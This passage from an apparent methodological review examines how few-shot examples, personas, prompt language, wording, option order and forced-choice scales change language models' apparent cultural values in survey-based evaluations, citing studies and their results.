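When Qwen picked an option, Arab examples raised its accuracy by 17.7 points and American examples by 17.1, so the gain from Arab examples need not have come from learning about Arab culture. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense transfers between cultures, but a simpler explanation is that any examples would have taught Qwen how to take the test. In the completion version, Arab examples helped both models slightly more than American ones did.

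ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, picked the correct option much less often with Arab examples than with none, so a score with examples can understate a model's knowledge. The experiment shows how much of a gain can be unrelated to the culture in the examples. It doesn't show how another country's examples would change answers about values, because its questions have correct answers.

### A persona with and without real opinions

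Liu and colleagues' 144-question comparison with global opinion is a better-controlled test on values. It had three conditions. The first named no country. The second added a persona by telling the model to answer as people from a given country would. The third kept the persona and added the country's real answers to five other questions, as percentages for each option.

The first two conditions also had five examples to show the model how to write its percentages. The percentages in these examples were random, and the prompt included an instruction not to follow them. In one example, 35.47 percent of people did not trust people they know personally at all. The third condition therefore keeps the number and format of the examples in the second but replaces the random percentages with real ones.

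The team also repeated each condition with the whole prompt in the country's language. The table gives the Wasserstein score, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged over eight models, for five of the ten countries:

| Country | Prompt language | No country named | Persona | Persona and real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | English | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| China | Chinese | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.877 |
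| Germany | English | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| Germany | German | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.890 |
| Japan | English | 0.842 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| Japan | Japanese | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Vietnam | English | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| Vietnam | Vietnamese | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.866 |
| Argentina | English | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| Argentina | Spanish | 0.867 | 0.878 | 0.883 |

For China in English, the persona and the real examples each added 0.024. Together they brought the models closer by a modest amount, about a seventh of a step on a four-point question. For Germany in English, the persona helped, but the real examples slightly lowered the average. None of the other nine countries showed such a drop.

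Models differed in how much they gained from the examples. For China in English, GPT-5's score rose from 0.835 to 0.895 with the persona and then only to 0.900 with the examples, so it could already describe Chinese opinion when told to. DeepSeek-V3 gained more from the examples than from the persona, rising from 0.795 to 0.828 with the persona and then to 0.878 with the examples. For Germany in English, the examples lowered GPT-5's score from 0.913 to 0.898.

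The choice of questions may have contributed to the German result. For Germany, the real examples used five different questions from the random ones, so the topics changed along with the percentages. For Japan, both sets used the same five questions, which makes it the cleanest comparison in the study. There, the real percentages added 0.014 in English and 0.005 in Japanese.

Changing the prompt's language improved the match in over 82 percent of the 240 comparisons between models, countries and conditions. In the table, the only exception is Argentina with real examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompting in Spanish may lead a model toward the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. The language and the examples both indicate the country, and this overlap may be why the examples added less in Chinese than in English.

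Liu and colleagues also tried three formatting examples instead of five, and different random percentages. Each model's country scores correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more, so the ranking of countries hardly depends on those details. But a correlation can't detect a change that raises all the scores equally. Random percentages tend to spread over all the options, and spread-out answers get better Wasserstein scores when people are divided. If the models imitated that spread despite the instruction, the formatting examples raised their scores without making their answers more like those of any particular group.

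### Knowing opinions and simulating them

A model may be able to describe how a group answers without being able to answer as its members would. Meister and colleagues measured this difference by asking models either to state percentages or to write 30 individual answers. The prompts first included only a persona, then a persona and five examples of the group's real opinions. The examples came from questions on topics similar to the one being asked, but with the most different answer distributions, so that a model could not do well by copying them.

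These are the total variation errors on questions where countries disagree. Giving every option the same probability produces an error of 0.486.

| Model | Percentages: persona | Percentages: with examples | 30 answers: persona | 30 answers: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.275 | 0.208 | 0.338 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.378 | 0.341 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.327 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.312 |
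| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.374 | 0.327 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.397 | 0.314 | 0.432 | 0.366 |

The examples helped every model with both tasks. Meister and colleagues define the gap between knowing and simulating as

gap = (error with 30 answers / error with percentages) − 1

By this formula, GPT-4's gap grew from 18 percent with the persona to 44 percent with examples, and the other four models' gaps grew too. Part of the growth is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn perfectly from the real distribution would be off by 0.092 on average. But the examples improved what the models could state about a country more than they improved the models' imitation of its people.

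How much examples help also depends on how well the model does with the group's name alone. On American political and social questions, GPT-4's error for groups such as Democrats and men fell from 0.400 with no group named to 0.181 with a persona naming the group, and examples lowered it only to 0.179. On a survey about which books people would read, the persona raised GPT-4's error from 0.230 to 0.248, and examples lowered it to 0.208. The models stereotyped Democrats as keen readers, predicting on average that 25 percent would be "very likely" to read a given book, when only 12 percent of real Democrats said so. Real examples corrected much of this error.

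### A cleaner comparison

None of these studies of values can separate all four effects, but an experiment with four conditions could come close. Its prompts would not name a country, because a persona would supply the same information as the examples. The scores in the table are invented to show how a researcher would interpret the result for China.

| Condition | Invented score | What the change from the row above isolates |
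|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.80 | — |
| Examples on unrelated topics | 0.83 | learning the format, and being shown labels in some order |
| Answers from another country | 0.84 | seeing people's answers to questions about values |
| Answers from China | 0.87 | information about China in particular |

Only 0.03 of the 0.07 gain between the first and last rows depends on the answers being Chinese, so comparing just those two rows would overstate the effect of Chinese values.

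The unrelated examples should use the same labels as the survey without expressing any values. For a four-point scale, a researcher could ask how many moons the Earth has, how many wheels a bicycle has, how many sides a triangle has and how many legs a horse has, so that each label is used once. Averaging the results over all 24 orders of the examples would remove most of the order effect, and the spread between orders would show its size.

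The example questions should be the same for both countries, but the countries' answers should differ, or the two conditions will contain the same labels. Each label should also appear equally often in both sets. Otherwise a model that repeats frequent labels could appear to have inferred a profile. Some test questions should cover topics that none of the examples touch, because a model could answer immigration questions consistently with immigration examples without having inferred a profile of the country.

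Some countries are easier to match than others, so the researcher should score both sets of answers against both populations. If S(A | B) is the score against country A's population after examples from country B, then

profile effect = ½ · [S(A | A) − S(A | B) + S(B | B) − S(B | A)]

Suppose the scores against China are 0.87 after Chinese examples and 0.84 after German ones, and the scores against Germany are 0.89 after German examples and 0.87 after Chinese ones. The effect is ½ · (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.025. If the examples only spread out the answers, all four scores would rise, but the effect would be about zero. The researcher should also score every test question, including those the model answered like the target country from the start.

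### When few-shot answers measure a leaning

Few-shot answers can measure a default leaning if the examples reveal nothing about the respondent. The questions about moons and bicycles come close to this, and they may be the best option for a base model that doesn't otherwise answer in the right format. The result is convincing only if it stays much the same when the examples are reordered or replaced with other neutral ones. If a model seems religious after one set of trivia and secular after another, the choice of trivia is determining its answers.

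Using real answers to value questions as few-shot examples changes what the prompt measures. A model that gives Chinese-looking answers after five real Chinese answers can recognize a pattern of opinion and continue it. This requires knowledge and steerability, but a model with a strongly Western default could still do it well. A model that fails may lack the knowledge, or it may have lost steerability in post-training, as the models trained on one-sided dilemmas did.

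Researchers could still learn something about a model's default from value-laden examples by using opposite sets of them. They could give the model one, two or three clearly religious answers, then the same number of equally clear secular ones, and record how many of each it takes to change the model's answer to a new question. In the Bayesian calculation, a model that starts at 4 to 1 for the secular outlook needs two religious examples with an L of 3 before it favors the religious outlook, while one that starts at 20 to 1 needs three. It would be difficult to find religious and secular answers that are equally informative, but researchers could estimate how informative each answer is from how real respondents' answers correlate.

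## Do wording, answer order and scale change the apparent culture?

Even when asking the religion question zero-shot, a researcher has to choose its wording, the order of its options and whether its scale has a midpoint. These choices have nothing to do with culture, yet they often change a model's apparent leaning noticeably. The size of the problem depends on which choice changes, on the model and on what researchers count as consistent.

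### Eight wordings and two countries

Small changes matter because countries' averages are close together. Suppose a researcher puts one survey item, scored from 0 to 1, to a model in eight wordings that mean the same thing, and gets these scores:

0.50, 0.74, 0.58, 0.70, 0.46, 0.78, 0.54, 0.66

The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.12. If people average 0.55 in country A and 0.69 in country B, four of the wordings place the model nearer A and four nearer B. A researcher who tried only one wording would get a definite answer, but could as easily have got the opposite one.

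The mean, 0.62, is exactly halfway between the two countries' scores, so averaging doesn't show which country the model is closer to. The mean's standard error is 0.12/√8, or about 0.04, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.72 and includes both scores.

More wordings would narrow the interval. More questions would also help, but only if the wording pushes different answers in different directions, so that the shifts cancel. Some changes in wording push most answers the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendly tone and a combative tone both moved their models, on average, toward the secular, self-expressive corner of the cultural map. Asking more questions in a friendly tone would not remove that shift.

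### Reversed options and number-only replies

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much a question's layout affects models' answers. They gave 180 questions with four-point scales to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They chose the questions from the Pew and WVS items that Durmus and colleagues assembled, using only ones with answers from each of 15 countries.

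The prompts varied in answer order and reply format. In one version of the religion question, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and another version reversed the order. The prompts also asked for either the number alone or the full text of the chosen option. These changes significantly affected all five models' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

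This is a demanding benchmark for a model that gives only one option per question. On a four-point scale, moving to the next option is a change of 0.33, so a model that moves one step on about a third of the questions shifts by 0.114 on average. National averages can change by much smaller amounts. But researchers often compare single answers from models with national averages, so the benchmark is relevant to their results.

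Reversing the answer options changes the results most when a model favors a particular label, such as "A", as every model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested did. Averaging the results from the two orders gives a middling answer that hides this bias, so researchers should also report the difference between them.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether these problems affect all multiple-choice tests or mainly those about opinions. The study tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three sets about beliefs and values, including WVS items. It measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produce the most common answer. If eight out of ten versions produce "agree", consistency is 0.8.

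| What changed | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Overall, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. Using near synonyms affected both kinds almost equally, while changing the order of the options made answers to both less consistent, especially for belief questions.

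The figures for option order are valid only if the scoring tracked each option's content as its letter changed. A program that compared only the letters would mark a model as inconsistent even if it chose "very important" every time. The 0.485 for factual questions is low enough to make the scoring worth checking, because a model that can answer a question correctly should usually choose the same answer in any position.

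The words on a scale can also matter. People who take the European Social Survey see a card with labelled answers, but researchers sometimes give models only a range of numbers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that a bare range was the main reason simulated respondents reversed some country rankings. Labelling both ends of the scale removed the reversals in both models, with the same questions and respondents. Without those labels, researchers could have mistaken confusion about the scale for a lack of knowledge about the countries.

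### Four definitions of consistency

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave an influential warning about wording. They studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options for each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

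The team first listed the options without requiring the model to choose one. The most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option for 75.8 percent of the statements, while three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 argued for both sides. The team then added a demand to choose, and one version warned that the user would otherwise lose their job. Some models picked an option more often after this change, but GPT-4 still rarely did.

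They then tried ten wordings of the opening question on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of asking how it perceives the statements, moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That distance, about 3, is greater than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under one wording and disagreed with them under another, and Mistral did so with 14. Yet both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the map under all ten wordings.

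The requested format also affected the answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked for something like a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance, the usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed the other way. This one-sided change suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees with a statement, whatever the statement's politics. They advise researchers to make local claims about the setting they tested rather than global claims about a model's values.

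A few months later, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics. They then compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They also tested 165 people on paraphrases and related questions, and found that models with at least 34 billion weights were about as consistent as the people, or more consistent.

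Their measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, tracks changes in the probabilities that a model gives to supporting and opposing something. It is 0 when these probabilities never change and about 0.46 when the model keeps switching between 100% support and 100% opposition. On related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29.

The comparison favors the models. The researchers recorded only which option each person chose, so someone who switches from yes to no counts as having completely reversed their view. A model that alternates between 60 and 40 percent support also changes its most likely answer, but it scores only about 0.07. This may help explain why the base version of Llama 3 did even better, at 0.12. A model whose probabilities hardly depend on the question can look very consistent without having any opinion.

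Moore and colleagues also found that models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. This is a problem for cultural surveys, which rely on contested subjects such as abortion and divorce to tell countries apart.

The studies define consistency differently:

| Study | A model is consistent if | Main result |
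|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | it never agrees with a statement under one wording and disagrees under another | GPT-3.5 failed on 23 of 62 statements |
| Moore and colleagues | its answer probabilities stay similar | large models did about as well as people |
| Kamal and colleagues | most versions of a prompt produce the same answer | 0.888 for paraphrased belief questions, 0.328 for reordered options |
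| Khan and colleagues | its answers shift by less than countries differ | shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries |

Suppose a model agrees with a statement under nine wordings and disagrees under the tenth. Röttger and colleagues would count the model as contradicting itself, while Kamal and colleagues would score its consistency at 0.9.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Modest rewording usually has little effect on larger models' answers, but changing how a prompt presents the options can alter them a great deal. Even a fairly consistent model may not be consistent enough for cultural comparisons, because countries can differ by only about 0.1. Broad results are more stable. For example, GPT-4o stayed in the self-expression half of Nguyen and Ahmad's map even though its noise exceeded the differences between models on six of the ten items.

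### Preferences between cover letters

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences that might show up in a decision. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and used 100 pairs for each of the six Hofstede dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, and the team varied four features of the task:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
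- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant
- whether the prompt asked for reasons as well as a rating

The table shows the size of each effect, with an asterisk where p is below 0.01. The columns use different formulas, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Scale length | Role | Giving reasons |
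|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Thirteen of the 24 effects have an asterisk, so the apparent preferences often depended on the task. Ratings on long-term orientation changed a lot when the prompt gave a different role or asked for reasons, but ratings on power distance hardly changed.

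Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but this is debatable because their hiring manager worked for an organization "focused on improvement and progress", a description that could favor letters about long-term goals. When they asked for reasons, they told the model to explain itself before rating the letter, but their answer template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have rated the letter before writing any reasons, so the effect may come from the longer prompt rather than from reasoning.

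The team also tested whether a few cultural dimensions group countries the same way all six do. The models filled in Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, 13 per model. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by only some of them. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance, and the same was true when the researchers used real human scores. A model that looks American on individualism may therefore not look American on the other dimensions, but this is a limitation of the dimensions as much as of the models.

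### Steering toward a country's answers

Another of Khan and colleagues' experiments tested steerability. One prompt told the models to imagine being a person from a given country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. The other was a few-shot prompt that a program called DSPy had optimized using half of the questions and the corresponding human answers. The team then calculated

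ratio = (average distance between models and countries) / (average distance between countries)

A ratio of 1 means the models are as close to the countries as the countries are to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with the instructions and 1.94 with the optimized prompt. Even the best single models had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38, respectively.

A ratio somewhat above 1 is unsurprising, because individual answers vary more than national averages. A standard deviation of 0.114 means that two countries typically differ by 0.114 · √2, or about 0.16, on a question. If 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a country's people choose the four options, a person there typically differs from the national average by 0.33. A real respondent would therefore have a ratio of about 2, so the 1.94 looks much less like a failure.

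The 6.14 is harder to interpret. Multiplying it by 0.16 would put the models almost the full length of the scale away from human averages on a typical question, while random answers would be about 0.37 away from an average in the middle. Perhaps the researchers calculated the 0.114 and the distances differently. The models may also have confused the two ends of the scale, which examples would help to correct. Either way, the instructions evidently worked badly, but the 6.14 shouldn't be read as an exact measure of cultural distance.

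### What can a forced choice show?

A scale with no midpoint makes a model lean one way even when it would otherwise answer neutrally. Much of the argument about this concerns the value of human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included an asteroid devastating Earth and receiving a kayak. The question was "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the models were told to reply only with A or B.

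The team asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. They then gave every outcome a utility, a number that says how strongly the model prefers it, such that

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

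To compare countries, the team used different numbers of lives as outcomes and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a] lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in the United States below those in China, and those in China below those in Pakistan.

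The size of such a ratio depends heavily on a, which measures how much the utility rises with the number of lives. If b₁ − b₂ is 1.15, the ratio is 10 when a is 0.5 but only 2.7 when a is 1.15. A model whose utility rises little with the number of lives can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate from a modest preference between countries.

Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's preference for some countries over others came from the lack of a neutral option. They asked it to choose between saving a person from one country or a person from another, using every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favored some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

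Khan and colleagues asked about one life from each country and averaged the ratings. They did not recalculate the exchange rates, so this was not an exact replication. But their result shows that GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappears when the prompt lets it treat them equally.

Mazeika and colleagues still have good reasons to take forced choices seriously. Economists often use them, and a model with no preference need not produce a ranking. GPT-4o often picks A when it has no clear preference, but asking in both orders makes those answers split evenly. Averaging the two orders also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, it should have valued the lives of people in each about equally.

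The largest models' preferences were also consistent with one another. Among three outcomes, they formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 percent of the time. A model choosing at random would do so a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages and when the questions contained typing errors, were reworded, used different labels or followed unrelated software work.

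Those correlations don't settle whether the model values lives differently by country. On a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts, correlations can stay high even if small differences between similar outcomes change. The prompt also describes the outcomes as observations about the world and doesn't ask the model whom it would rescue, so preferring the news that someone in Pakistan has survived isn't quite the same as valuing that person's life more.

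A neutral answer isn't conclusive either. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright, and post-training could have taught it to choose "No preference" on a sensitive subject. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which examines tests of social bias, gives this view some support. A neutral option rarely changed the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and how often a model chose it was a poor predictor of how biased its other answers were.

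Many forced choices hide a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that they preferred the options equally or that their preference depended on the situation. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2 to 100 percent of the time.

Both sides may be right about what they measured. A forced choice can reveal a real tendency that acts as a tie-breaker, but it doesn't show that the model would express this tendency if it had another option. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-4o favors some countries when it must choose, but the evidence doesn't show that it values lives unequally. Similarly, a model that calls religion "rather important" on a scale with no midpoint might not do so if it could choose a neutral answer.

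In a later reply, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether the forced choices are as coherent as they seem. They took 100 statements from the original list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For a statement about a new medicine, for example, the versions could range from slight relief to a complete cure. The models compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements. A model passed if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

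| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, but here the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test counts a single small dip as a failure, yet it passes a model that chooses all seven versions equally often and so doesn't distinguish between them. Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about its values because only one let it reason before choosing.

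## Do the prompt's language and a named perspective change the apparent culture?

Telling a model to answer as an Egyptian gives it information about a country, and asking the question in Arabic might too, whereas reversing the order of the answer options does not. If the answers change with the language or the named perspective, the model may be drawing on what it has learned about Egypt, so the change is not necessarily noise.

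Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared the two cues on a large scale. The study first appeared as a 2025 preprint and later in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. It put 63 items, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the WVS, to ten models from the United States, Europe and China. The researchers used 11 languages and paired each with one country, such as Turkish with Turkey and Arabic with Egypt. Every item came in four versions:

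| Version | Language of the prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No perspective | local | none |
| General human | local | reply from the perspective of a human |
| Named culture, local language | local | reply from the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person |
| Named culture, English | English | the same |

Each prompt ran 12 times, which makes 10 × 63 × 11 × 4 × 12 = 332,640 answers.

### Who is answering?

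When the prompt named no perspective, which most studies treat as the neutral version, the models unexpectedly answered sometimes as a human would and sometimes as an AI. Asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 answered either 1, "very important", or 4, "not at all important". One of its 4s came with the explanation that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure.

An average of such answers can look like a cultural position. If GPT-4 answers 4 as an AI in a share p of its replies and 1 as a human in the rest, its average is 1 + 3p. If 20 percent of its replies were as an AI, it would score 1.6, close to the Japanese average of 1.64. At 46 percent, it would score 2.38, close to the Egyptian average of 2.39. Its score would shift from near Japan's to near Egypt's even though its rating of leisure as a human stayed the same.

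The religion question has the same weakness. A 4 could come from a model answering as a secular person or from one answering as software, which has no religion. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the two Claude models and Gemini seemed more likely than others to answer as an AI, so some apparent differences in values between models may only reflect how often they do this. They did not count how often it happened, and they included the version with no perspective only in the analysis of usable answers.

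That analysis shows that models answer more often when the prompt specifies the respondent more narrowly. GPT-4 gave a usable answer 55 percent of the time with no perspective, 75 percent when asked to respond as a general human, and 96 percent when asked in English to respond as a person from a named culture. The rate also varied by language. As a general human, GPT-4 gave usable answers to 91 percent of the English prompts but only 36 percent of the Farsi ones, so its profiles in the two languages are based on different sets of answers.

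Telling the model to answer as a human removes the ambiguity, but it also assigns a role, so the result is no longer simply the model's default leaning. Researchers could instead keep the bare question, ask for a short reason, and report answers given as a human separately from those given as an AI. Asking for a reason can change the answer, but the researcher would know whether the model was rating leisure for a human or for an AI.

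### A named culture works better than a local language

The religion question shows the general pattern well. These are average answers on the scale from 1, "very important", to 4, "not at all important":

| Country | People | Models: local language, general human | Models: English, named culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.08 |
| Turkey | 1.52 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| India | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.27 |
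| United States | 2.30 | 2.79 | 2.28 |
| Russia | 2.46 | 3.13 | 2.40 |
| Netherlands | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.29 |

Changing only the prompt's language moved the models' average rating of religion's importance in roughly the right direction, from 1.89 in Arabic to 3.43 in Chinese (higher means less important). Naming the culture in an English prompt brought the answers much closer to those of most countries, though they were too religious for Indians and too secular for the Dutch. Individual models could behave quite differently from the average. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00).

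Religion is one of the items on which the models did best. To measure the match more generally, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated two kinds of correlation. The first, across countries on a single question or dimension, shows whether the models give higher scores for countries where people's own scores are higher. The second, across questions within a single country, shows whether the models' overall pattern of answers resembles that country's.

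| Average correlation with people | Local language, general human | Local language, named culture | English, named culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across countries, per Hofstede dimension | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Across countries, per WVS question | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across WVS questions, per country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The last row is higher partly because all countries share some patterns. In each of the 11, for example, people find divorce easier to justify than suicide, and a model that reproduces this pattern scores higher whichever country it is supposed to represent.

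Changing the prompt's language did change the models' answers. On the WVS items, the answers varied between languages nearly as much as they varied between named cultures in English, but the variation between languages had little to do with the differences between people. One likely reason is that prompts in Turkish and Dutch differ in every word, including the labels on the scale, while English prompts for a Turkish and a Dutch person differ only in the word that names the culture. A local language is also a vague cue, since someone who writes to an assistant in Turkish has not asked it to answer as a Turk. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté add that models may have learned how cultures compare mainly from English text.

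The same reasoning may explain why combining the two cues added nothing on average. Once a prompt names a Turkish person, writing it in Turkish tells the model little more about the country but brings back all the differences in wording. This would do the most harm when the test compares countries, because each country's prompt then has its own wording, and should matter less when it compares questions within one country, where the language stays the same. The table fits this account, since the combination did clearly worse than English on the first row and about equally well on the last.

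Some countries differed from the average. The combination matched people better than English did for China (0.53 against 0.43), India and Turkey, but worse for Egypt and Russia.

Naming a culture can also lead models to reproduce stereotypes of it instead of its values. Only 25 percent of Japanese respondents included hard work among the five most important qualities for children to learn. The models chose it 51 percent of the time when prompted in Japanese to answer as a general human, and 73 percent of the time when prompted in English to answer as a Japanese person. Some replies contained explicit stereotypes. Gemini's answer as a Dutch person included a plan to organize bike tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several Russian answers with "Comrade".

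### The pull of four countries

Whatever the prompt, the answers tended to stay closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The table compares the models' answers to English prompts with two populations, the one they were supposed to represent and Americans:

| Told to answer as | Correlation with that country | Correlation with the United States |
|---|---|---|
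| a Dutch person | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| an Arab person (Egypt) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| a Russian person | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| a Chinese person | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| a Brazilian person | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| a Turkish person | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| an Indian person | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Among the 11 populations, Indians had the second-lowest correlation with the models' "Indian" answers, above only the Chinese. The Arab perspective moved the models furthest from their usual profile, but their answers still matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians. Tao and colleagues had similarly found that naming a country brought models' answers closer to that country's for most countries, but not nearly all.

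In the human data, the four populations answer these questions in similar ways, so a model whose default is near one of them will be fairly near the others. This makes Japan's presence in the group less surprising.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report that, by default, the models stay near the middle of the scale on many items but are firmly progressive on a few social questions, including some on which countries differ most. Across all prompts, the models rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.71 out of 10 on average, while people averaged 4.64. For China, the figures were 8.39 and 2.32. Naming a culture usually lowered the rating where it should have, but not nearly enough, and some models never went below 5 for any country.

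Unbalanced training text is probably part of the cause, but it can't easily explain why Llama matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil. Llama's developer had fine-tuned it for Hindi and Portuguese, but not for Dutch or Japanese.

The models also don't simply hold the views of these four populations. Asked whether the environment or the economy should come first, the models favored the environment in 98 percent of their answers, while more than half of the respondents in the United States and Japan chose the economy. The correlations don't reflect this disagreement because the researchers excluded the item, on which the models hardly varied.

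### Mentioning a user, playing a role and making a forecast

A prompt can name a country in several ways, and the differences turn out to matter. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three of them in a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. In English, the prompts for Egypt would read:

- "I am from Egypt", which only describes the user
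- "Answer as if you are from Egypt", which assigns a persona
- "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?", which asks for a forecast

A fourth version of the prompt changed only the language. The team put 101 WVS questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. This produced 21,008 answers. They measured whether each prompt moved a model toward the right population with

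alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the model's answer to the plain English question, R is its answer to the new prompt, H is the distribution of people's answers and d is a distance from 0 to 1. For most questions this is the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum. If the plain answer is 0.40 away from Egyptians' answers and the forecast is 0.25 away, the alignment is 0.15. A negative result means that the prompt moved the model the wrong way.

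| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting gave the best result for every model except Claude, for which the three ways of naming a country were about equal. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, forecasting did better than the persona in all 13 countries. Gemini's score is a little less certain because Gemini gave a usable forecast only 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.4. The language-only column is not strictly comparable with the rest because its target was everyone who took the survey in that language, whatever their country.

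These gains look small next to how much the answers moved. GPT-5.4's forecasts were 0.261 away from its plain English answers, but their distance from people's answers fell by only 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the model picked one option and people disagree with one another.

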